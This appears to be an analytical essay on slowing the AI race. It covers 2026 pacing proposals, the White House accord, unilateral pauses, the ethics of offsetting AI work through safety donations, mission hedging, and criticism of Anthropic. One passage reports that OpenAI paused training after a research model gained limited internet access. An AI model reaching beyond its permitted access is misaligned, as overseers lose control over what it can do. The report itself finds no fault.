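Developers that are behind also have less reason to hold back. In the pacing equilibrium of *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the follower races until it catches up, and only the leader holds back.

It may be enough for a while if only a few large developers hold back. If the danger comes from the most capable system, as in both papers, a developer that is far behind adds no danger until it gets close to the leaders. Suppose the leaders are six months ahead and slow to half speed. A follower moving at the leaders' original speed would catch up in 12 months, and one moving at 70 percent of that speed would take 30 months.

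The same calculation helps to answer the objection that foreign rivals would gain from a slowdown. They would gain, and American companies would eventually lose their lead if they slowed down alone. But Chinese developers have much less computing power, and they may advance more slowly with fewer new American methods and models to learn from. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that even an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. A lead of some months could provide part of that time. The lead would not prevent the misuse of open-weight models, which also depends on developers behind the frontier.

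### The proposals of 2026

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier". As quoted by Reece (2026), it says society may need "the option to buy time" to address risks and strengthen oversight. The signatories ask for the means to slow AI development but don't specify how fast it should go.

#### Limits on computing power and risk

AI Futures Project suggests minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety that could leave as little as 5 percent for capability research. Inspectors could check these shares more easily than judge how dangerous a model is. But capability research could still speed up under a fixed share. If a company's computing power grows as fast as the world's stock of it, about 3.3 times a year, 5 percent of next year's total will equal 16.5 percent of this year's. AI that makes research more productive would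 speed it up further.

AI Futures Project has also proposed ceilings on risk. These would address the danger more directly, but someone would have to estimate the risk, and estimates differ so widely that a developer could probably find a credible one below almost any ceiling.

#### Amodei's plan and antitrust law

Amodei's plan, published in September, has three parts. Every frontier developer would give outside evaluators the same kind of ongoing access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Democratic governments would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators whatever its rivals did, but not to a slower pace. According to Fudenberg and Koh, Hassabis, Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon expressed support for pacing.

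Amodei concedes that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit output, and a joint decision to delay better models could look like such an agreement. A safety motive may not be a valid defense, since in 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work.

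Antitrust concerns have some merit, because companies that agree to slow down might also keep prices high and newcomers out. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who fear that government intervention would mainly protect established firms. But antitrust law still allows much of what the companies want. Each can admit evaluators or slow down on its own, and together they can ask Congress to limit the pace of development. If Congress does so, they can obey the law without making any agreement with one another.

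*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines legislation that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators, and would set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. By then, evaluators had begun work at Anthropic. Amodei still wants to keep export controls on China while seeking its cooperation on safety, and notes that the White House has set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents.

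#### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers. Companies are to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and use. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an independent outsider does the same, and a board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

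The accord creates no new legal requirements. According to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), Trump called it "morally binding" and spoke of a committee of about ten people to oversee it. According to the same report, the companies were already taking some of the measures or had promised to take them.

More importantly for a race, the accord doesn't limit speed, so a company could pass every audit while developing AI as fast as it can. Trump also backed a rapid expansion of data centres, as The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports. Still, outside auditors could make it easier to verify a later agreement that does limit speed, if they can see internal models and share their findings outside the company.

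#### OpenAI's capability limits

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). The limits would change over time, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one.

Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model typically gives a one in ten chance to the word that actually comes next, its perplexity is 10. Better models have lower perplexity. It takes little compute to calculate, and developers could test unreleased models on the same text.

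Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity is easy to manipulate and misses much of what makes models capable. A limit on perplexity would also push developers towards reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at long tasks without making it better at predicting text. The objection seems right, because in the GLM-5.1 study described earlier, better tools and feedback improved results without changing the model or its perplexity. A workable limit would probably need several measures, including tests of what a model can do with good tools.

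| Proposal or agreement | Whom it binds | What it measures | What happens after a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project's minimum shares | Nobody yet | Use of computing power | Rivals get any capability research disguised as safety research |
| Amodei's embedded evaluators | Anthropic, by its own choice | Safety practices, incidents and alignment | The evaluators report it |
| Amodei's outline for legislation | Nobody yet | Risk, test results and speed | Depends on the law |
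| White House accord | Six companies, voluntarily | Whether safety controls work | Auditors tell the board, with no new legal penalty |
| OpenAI's capability limits | Nobody yet | Perplexity | Depends on what developers agree |

The accord is the only one of these that already covers several rivals, and it is also one of the least demanding.

### Restraint by one company

A company can hold back without an agreement. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (2026). From 20 September to 1 October, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI writes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its frontier training now runs without live internet access.

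These pauses show that a leading developer can stop valuable work at short notice, but they are weaker evidence that it would accept a long delay. A rival working at full speed would have gained at most about eleven days from the September pause, and OpenAI could resume once it had fixed a specific problem. Gan estimates that even a drastic and lasting slowdown by one of three developers achieves only about 27 percent of what the same rule would achieve if it applied to all three.

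In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Critics cited that decision in November, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a leader whose rival never slows gains from pacing only if the hazard is above the upper limit, which is 2 percent a month in the example with safety at half speed. Below that limit, a firm that cares about profit would want to withdraw a unilateral promise to pause. But withdrawing it gives rivals less reason to believe that the firm would stop, and *Racing to Ruin* shows how much that belief matters. Amodei still writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

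Amodei argues that one company's good practices can also spread through the market. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few do, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. The evidence for this is Amodei's own account. The approach may work for practices that are easy to copy, but it is less likely to persuade a rival to give up months of progress.

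Some companies make their safeguards depend on what rivals do. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, allowed the company to loosen its requirements if another developer released a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened and judge that looser requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change and remain more careful than the other developer.

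A clause that lets developers loosen their safeguards when a rival is careless can either discourage carelessness or spread it. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the threat that everyone will race after one firm cheats can keep them all from racing. The clause could deter rivals similarly, but only if they would suffer from the loosened safeguards. A developer that doesn't care about safety would not be deterred, and the clause would then let the others be less careful too. With more developers, it is also more likely that at least one will trigger the clause.

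False alarms also make it harder for rivals to hold back together. Suppose that everyone resumes racing as soon as any developer appears to have cheated, and that each honest developer has a 1 percent chance a month of coming under false suspicion. An agreement among three developers would have a 30 percent chance of collapsing by mistake within a year, and one among twelve would have a 76 percent chance. A safer clause would require an independent evaluator to confirm the breach and give the accused developer time to correct it. Any loosening of the agreement's limits would end once the developer had corrected the breach.

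## Can people who fund or work for AI companies make up for it by paying for safety?

An engineer at an AI company, or a saver who owns its shares, can't slow the industry or negotiate with rivals, but both can give money to safety research, and many do. Whether that makes up for their part in the company's work depends on what their labour or money changes, and on a moral question that philosophers have discussed mostly in relation to eating meat and flying.

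### The ethics of offsetting

*Moral offsetting* (Foerster, 2019) examines the idea that good actions can make up for bad ones. In the opening example, Jeff has given up meat because of the harm to animals. He then calculates that eating meat for a year would do as much harm as he could prevent by giving $200 to animal charities. He would rather give an extra $200 and eat meat than do neither, so he does both.

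The animals that Jeff eats are not the ones his donation saves. Carbon offsets seem to avoid this problem, because the climate stays the same if as much carbon leaves the air as enters it. By that reasoning, an average American could keep emitting more than 14 tonnes a year for $210 in offsets. Baras (2022), in *Carbon Offsetting*, denies that emitting and then offsetting is morally equivalent to not emitting.

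Barry and Cullity (2021) ask a question that fits AI better, because it concerns risk: if one action exposes people to too much risk and a second lowers their risk by the same amount, does the second make the pair permissible? They answer that it sometimes does, and Barry (2022), in *Offsetting and Accountable Harm*, explains that this can depend on the form of the offset. "Sequestering" means taking as much carbon out of the air as one puts in, while "forestalling" means preventing another person's emissions, which leaves one's own carbon in the air. Barry and Cullity think that sequestering often makes the original action permissible and that forestalling typically doesn't. Berkey (2024), in *When Is It Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks?*, doubts that the distinction matters so much, and Byrne, in *Increasing the risk that someone will die*, defends offsetting one risk by reducing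 another equally.

A company does something like sequestering when it repairs a dangerous fault in its own model before anyone uses it. An employee who pays for research that makes a rival's model safer is doing something closer to forestalling, because their own company's model is as dangerous as before. Most donations to outside safety groups are probably forestalling, or a mixture of the two.

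It also matters who bears the risk. Elson (2024), in *Carbon Offsets and Shifting Harms*, accepts that carbon offsets probably move climate harms from some people to others, but argues that this need not be unjust. Paying for safety hardly raises this problem for human extinction, because anything that makes extinction less likely protects everyone the company endangered. It does raise the problem for smaller harms. For example, if a company's model helps criminals defraud pensioners, paying for research on deceptive AI does nothing for those pensioners.

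#### Wrongs too serious to offset

Anyone who accepts offsets has to decide which wrongs can be offset. In the blog post *Ethics Offsets*, Scott Alexander asks why a rich man couldn't save ten lives and then commit a murder. The best answer he can find is that the murderer crosses a line that less scrupulous people might then cross too. A later post, *Axiology, Morality, Law*, discusses the view of Amanda Askell, a philosopher who has since joined Anthropic. She thinks people may at best offset trivial wrongs, partly because someone who gets used to offsetting moral harms will usually do less good than someone who tries to be as moral as possible. Alexander agrees that people can offset carbon emissions but not destroying a city with a nuclear weapon.

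Work at an AI company is hard to place on this scale. One engineer's contribution is small, like one passenger's share of a flight's emissions, but it might contribute to a disaster worse than the loss of a city.

#### Additional work, done in time

A safety donation offsets nothing if the company would have paid for the work anyway, just as a carbon credit for protecting a forest is worthless if the owner never meant to cut it down.

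The greater difference is that people can remove carbon from the air, but they cannot reverse an extinction or recall a model's weights. They can offset such harms only in advance, by making them less likely, so timing matters. Suppose an employee plans to work for five years and then donate, and each year there is a 5 percent chance that it becomes too late for safety money to help. The donation then has a 23 percent chance of coming too late. Promising 29 percent more would restore its average value, but the donation would still achieve nothing if it came too late.

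### How much does each kind of support speed up AI?

Buying existing shares helps a company only by supporting its share price. Participants in an online discussion, *Which stocks or ETFs should you invest in*, disagreed about how much this matters. One saw no real evidence that buying listed shares has a material effect. Another leaned towards thinking it was fairly harmless, but was surprised by how large an effect Paul Christiano had estimated for selling shares.

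New capital goes directly to the company. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86* that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion when it went public on 19 November, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion.

The table gives the extra money a company might receive for each $1,000, using invented assumptions.

| How a person spends $1,000 | Extra money for the company | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Buying existing shares | $20 a year | The company's value rises by $1,000, and it sells new shares worth 2% of its value each year |
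| Buying new shares in a popular company | $100 | Other investors would have supplied 90% of the money |
| Buying new shares in a start-up nobody else will fund | $1,000 | No other investor would have stepped in |
| Paying for the company's products | $500 | Half the price covers the cost of serving the customer |

Customers fund AI companies too. Buying a subscription may help a company more than spending the same amount on its existing shares, and steady revenue also makes the company more attractive to investors. The effect is smaller when the company is so short of chips that another customer would have taken the subscriber's place.

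An employee's effect depends on who would otherwise have had the job. Suppose a researcher does a thousandth of the research at a company responsible for a third of frontier progress, and the next candidate would have achieved 80 percent as much. Each year of the researcher's work would then bring AI forward by about 35 minutes. Christiano's estimate for his own work on RLHF is much higher, at a few days, but he was unusually influential.

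If accelerating AI by a year raised the chance of extinction by 1 percentage point, the 35 minutes of acceleration from a year's employment would cause about 5,300 deaths on average. If $1 billion of safety work lowered the chance by 0.1 points, offsetting a year's employment would take a donation of about $670,000. That donation would fall to about $67,000 if safety work were ten times as effective as assumed, and rise to about $6.7 million if it were a tenth as effective.

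#### Is faster AI always more dangerous?

An early model by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) suggests that some people who fund or work for AI companies may have nothing to offset. It uses a 2008 survey of participants at a conference on catastrophic risks, whose median estimate was a 19 percent chance of human extinction by 2100. AI accounted for 5 percentage points of that, leaving 14 for everything else. The model assumes that safe advanced AI would end the other dangers, so each year sooner it arrives removes about 0.16 percentage points of risk.

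If AI arrives sooner, there is also less time to make it safe. If 20 more years of research would halve AI's 5 percent risk, each lost year adds 0.125 percentage points, and speeding up is slightly beneficial. If ten years would be enough, each lost year adds 0.25 points, and speeding up is harmful. Open Philanthropy concluded that the overall effect was unclear and had little confidence in the survey's estimates.

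The case for speed looks weaker now. In 2015, the first year the model covers, one year seemed a small part of the time left for safety research. Some forecasters now expect AI to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, so losing a year could mean losing most of the time left.

### Mission hedging

Some donors who fear AI buy shares in AI companies to help fund safety work, a strategy called mission hedging. If AI advances quickly, the shares should rise and provide money when safety work is most needed.

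Suppose that a fast and a slow world are equally likely. A dollar in AI shares becomes $3 in the fast world and $0.50 in the slow one, while a dollar in an index fund becomes $1.50 in both. If a dollar of safety spending does 4 units of good in the fast world and 1 in the slow one, AI shares produce on average

(3 × 4 + 0.5 × 1) / 2 = 6.25

and the index fund produces

(1.5 × 4 + 1.5 × 1) / 2 = 3.75

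| Value of a safety dollar in the fast and slow worlds | AI shares | Index fund |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 1 | 6.25 | 3.75 |
| 2.5 and 2.5 | 4.38 | 3.75 |
| 1 and 4 | 2.5 | 3.75 |

In the middle row, AI shares do better only because their average return is higher ($1.75 against $1.50), not because of the hedge. In the last row, they do worse despite the higher return, because the money arrives in the scenario where it does less good.

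Money for safety could easily be worth less if AI advances quickly. There might be no time to spend it, and other donors with AI shares would be rich at the same time and competing to fund the same few projects. The shares might also fail as a hedge, because a company's share price depends on whether it beats its rivals as well as on how fast AI advances. A donor could therefore own shares in a company that falls behind while AI advances quickly. Buying shares in several companies reduces that risk.

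In the discussion under *A generalized strategy of mission hedging*, one contributor names AI safety as one of the two most promising uses of mission hedging, but says that donors need a suitable investment and confidence in their cause, because they lose the freedom to switch to another. A later analysis, *Philanthropists probably shouldn't mission hedge AI progress*, compares mission hedging with the best ordinary mix of investments, bought partly with borrowed money. Mission hedging usually did worse over the range of assumptions tested.

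One reason for caution is that large price swings reduce long-term growth, because a share that halves has to double to recover. If two portfolios both have an average yearly return of 6.1 percent, one with a standard deviation of 15 percent grows by about 5 percent a year in the long run, while one with a standard deviation of 30 percent grows by only 1.6 percent. A donor who would have bought AI shares anyway for their expected profit loses nothing extra by giving the proceeds to safety, but shouldn't count the hedge as a large additional benefit.

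### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

In 2017 Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million over three years. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from influence over a likely leader in AI, and its head, Holden Karnofsky, took a seat on OpenAI's board. It also disclosed close personal ties between its staff and OpenAI's.

The grant supplied more than a fifth of the roughly $135 million that OpenAI raised in donations as a non-profit. Two years after the grant, Microsoft invested $1 billion, and Open Philanthropy's share of OpenAI's funding quickly shrank, along with whatever bargaining power came with it.

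Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, and Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined it that year. In November 2023 Toner and three other directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Most of the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within five days, and Toner lost her seat. The board's formal control was weak when the staff and the main investor opposed its decision.

This doesn't prove that the grant did more harm than good, because some of the safety researchers at OpenAI in those years did useful work, and some of the acceleration would have happened without Open Philanthropy's money. But a funder who supports a developer to gain influence should expect that influence to fade as richer backers arrive, while the company keeps whatever lead the money gave it.

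### Jaan Tallinn's investments

Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype, was an early investor in DeepMind and led Anthropic's first large funding round, of $124 million, in 2021. He has also given large sums to AI safety groups and co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI.

Tallinn has argued that well-known AI founders have no trouble raising money, so venture capitalists would probably have funded Anthropic from the start if he hadn't. If so, his investment did little to speed up AI, and it may have made him much richer. Suppose an investor puts in $10 million, and others would have supplied $9 million of that anyway. The investor has added $1 million to the company's funds. If the stake then grows a hundredfold, the investor has $1 billion to give away.

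By the same argument, if Anthropic would have existed anyway, he can't claim its safety research as a benefit of his investment, apart from anything his advice changed. The money he displaced may also have gone to another AI company. He acknowledges that investing in start-ups and then giving away the proceeds works badly if powerful AI comes soon, because private shares are hard to sell. Anthropic's shares began trading only in November 2026.

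### Should a careful developer be at the frontier?

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to build similar systems. The company argues that if powerful AI is coming anyway, developers who care about safety should be among the leaders so that they can study the most capable models, set an example and influence governments.

Suppose three developers are equally likely to win a race, and each would cause a catastrophe 20 percent of the time if it won. If a fourth joins with a 5 percent risk and the same chance of winning as the others, the overall risk falls from 20 to 16.25 percent. But a fourth competitor may make everyone hurry. If its arrival adds more than 3.75 percentage points to every developer's risk, including its own, the overall risk will be higher than it was with three.

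The argument is harder to defend if each developer has its own chance of causing a catastrophe, regardless of who finishes first. The newcomer then raises the total risk from 49 to 51 percent. To offset that increase, its research or example would have to cut each rival's risk from 20 to about 18.6 percent.

There is some evidence that Anthropic has set such an example. In 2023 it published a policy that tied its safeguards to its models' abilities. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable policies soon afterwards, and a dozen companies had them by 2025. Governments were also asking for such policies, so Anthropic wasn't solely responsible for their spread. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic tops 2026 AI Safety Index* reports that Anthropic also came first in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 ranking of nine developers, with a C+. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received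 an F, and no developer earned an A in any category.

Influence can also run the other way. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta once banned military uses of their models but gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. A company that has to stay at the frontier to do good can justify each compromise that keeps it there on similar grounds.

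Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thinks a developer can be the best of the alternatives and still fall short of what the situation requires. On this view, Anthropic's approach looks good to people who think safety mainly needs competent, conscientious work, and grim to people who think the problem is much harder. Much of the disagreement about the company is about how hard safety is, and better information about its conduct wouldn't resolve that.

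### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic went public, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories say Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". They accuse the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying in its own interest. They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Hiscott and Hendrycks report that more than 1,000 people signed within a week. The signatories include the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, several moral philosophers, and Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI built as fast as possible.

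The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) describes a gap between Anthropic's branding and its conduct. Constantin's *‘Not a safe AI company’* (2026) sets out the supporting charges that Anthropic offers self-improving AI to investors as an advantage, in February dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and lobbied to weaken safety bills.

Anthropic's statements to investors and its change of policy support the first two charges well. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes the danger as a vicious circle, in which looser commitments speed up development and faster development encourages developers to loosen them further. The lobbying charge is more debatable. Mowshowitz thought a leaked bill drafted by Anthropic was stronger than a rival proposal in some ways and weaker in others. But he wasn't sure it was better than no bill, because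 it would have overridden so many state laws.

Anthropic doesn't appear to have answered the statement directly. A week later its head, Dario Amodei, responded to an Axios article on the wider debate about human control. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports that he called that claim "absurd" and said that AI self-improvement might need limits. The company had also said that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of its code in September and was speeding up work on the next model. Critics could cite both as examples of the contradiction they complain about, while Amodei could reply that he has asked for limits on every company, including his own.

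A defender of Anthropic could also point out that some signatories have competing interests. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company, and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has advised xAI. That is a reason to check the charges, but readers can check most of them against public documents. A better defence is that a company can be unsafe and still be safer than the alternatives. The chair and the president of the Future of Life Institute both signed the statement in the same year their institute ranked Anthropic first.

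The statement therefore leaves open whether the world would be safer without Anthropic. Nate Soares, a signatory and the president of MIRI, isn't sure whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone because one could do it more safely than others (So8res 2026, *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*). He is sure that anyone who does so must do everything in their power to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary. By that standard, a company can't make up for building the technology through safety spending alone. It would also have to press for an enforceable slowdown, even at a commercial cost.

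### Pledges and dependence on AI wealth

AI companies are now producing fortunes large enough to transform safety funding. Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (2026). If they together owned a hypothetical 10 percent of a $1.5 trillion company, their pledges would total $120 billion, more than 60 times this year's philanthropic spending on AI safety.

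The founders have promised to give the money away, but they haven't promised to spend it on AI safety. They can also give away the shares without losing voting control, so the pledge reduces their financial interest in the race but not their power over the company. Someone with shares worth $15 billion who keeps a fifth of them still has $3 billion that depends on the company's success.

The OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI and held about 26 percent of the company after a restructuring in 2025, a stake then worth about $130 billion. Its $25 billion pledge covers medical research as well as resilience to AI. Its first large round of grants, about $40 million in December 2025, went to 208 community non-profits in the United States. In March 2026 it said it expected to spend at least $1 billion over the next year on several causes, including AI resilience.

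Safety groups that rely on such donors could lose funding if AI shares fall. *AI stocks could crash* notes that the wealth of many safety donors rises and falls with AI shares. Good Ventures, which funds most of Coefficient Giving's grants, apparently still had investments in Meta, and other donors have stakes in Anthropic. If donors like these provide 60 percent of a group's budget and halve their giving after a crash, the group loses 30 percent of its income. Other donors would probably be poorer at the same time, because AI shares are most likely to crash when other shares do. Similarly, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, many AI safety projects lost grants that its charitable fund had promised them.

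Depending on donors who own shares in AI companies may also affect what safety groups are willing to say. Suppose a non-profit with a yearly budget of $5 million finds a fault that delays a model and lowers a $1.5 trillion company's value by 1 percent. A donor who owns a thousandth of the company loses $15 million, three times the non-profit's budget. Even if the donor would gladly accept that loss, staff who know where their money comes from might soften a report without being asked, or choose an uncontroversial topic. Campaigns for a long pause are especially awkward, since success would reduce the wealth that funds them.

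Critics compare such donors to climate philanthropists who own oil shares. They are right to warn about incentives, but some people supported by AI wealth still speak out. Tallinn invested in Anthropic and co-founded the institute whose chair and president signed the statement against Anthropic. Smaller groups that depend on one or two donors have less freedom, and outsiders would seldom hear about a report that such a group decided not to write.

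Donors can reduce both kinds of dependence by selling some of their AI shares early and paying for several years of work in advance. A group with four years of funding in hand can survive a crash and publish findings its donors dislike. The donors would give up some profit if the shares kept rising, and lose part of their hedge against fast progress. This is probably still worthwhile for groups that audit or criticise the companies concerned.
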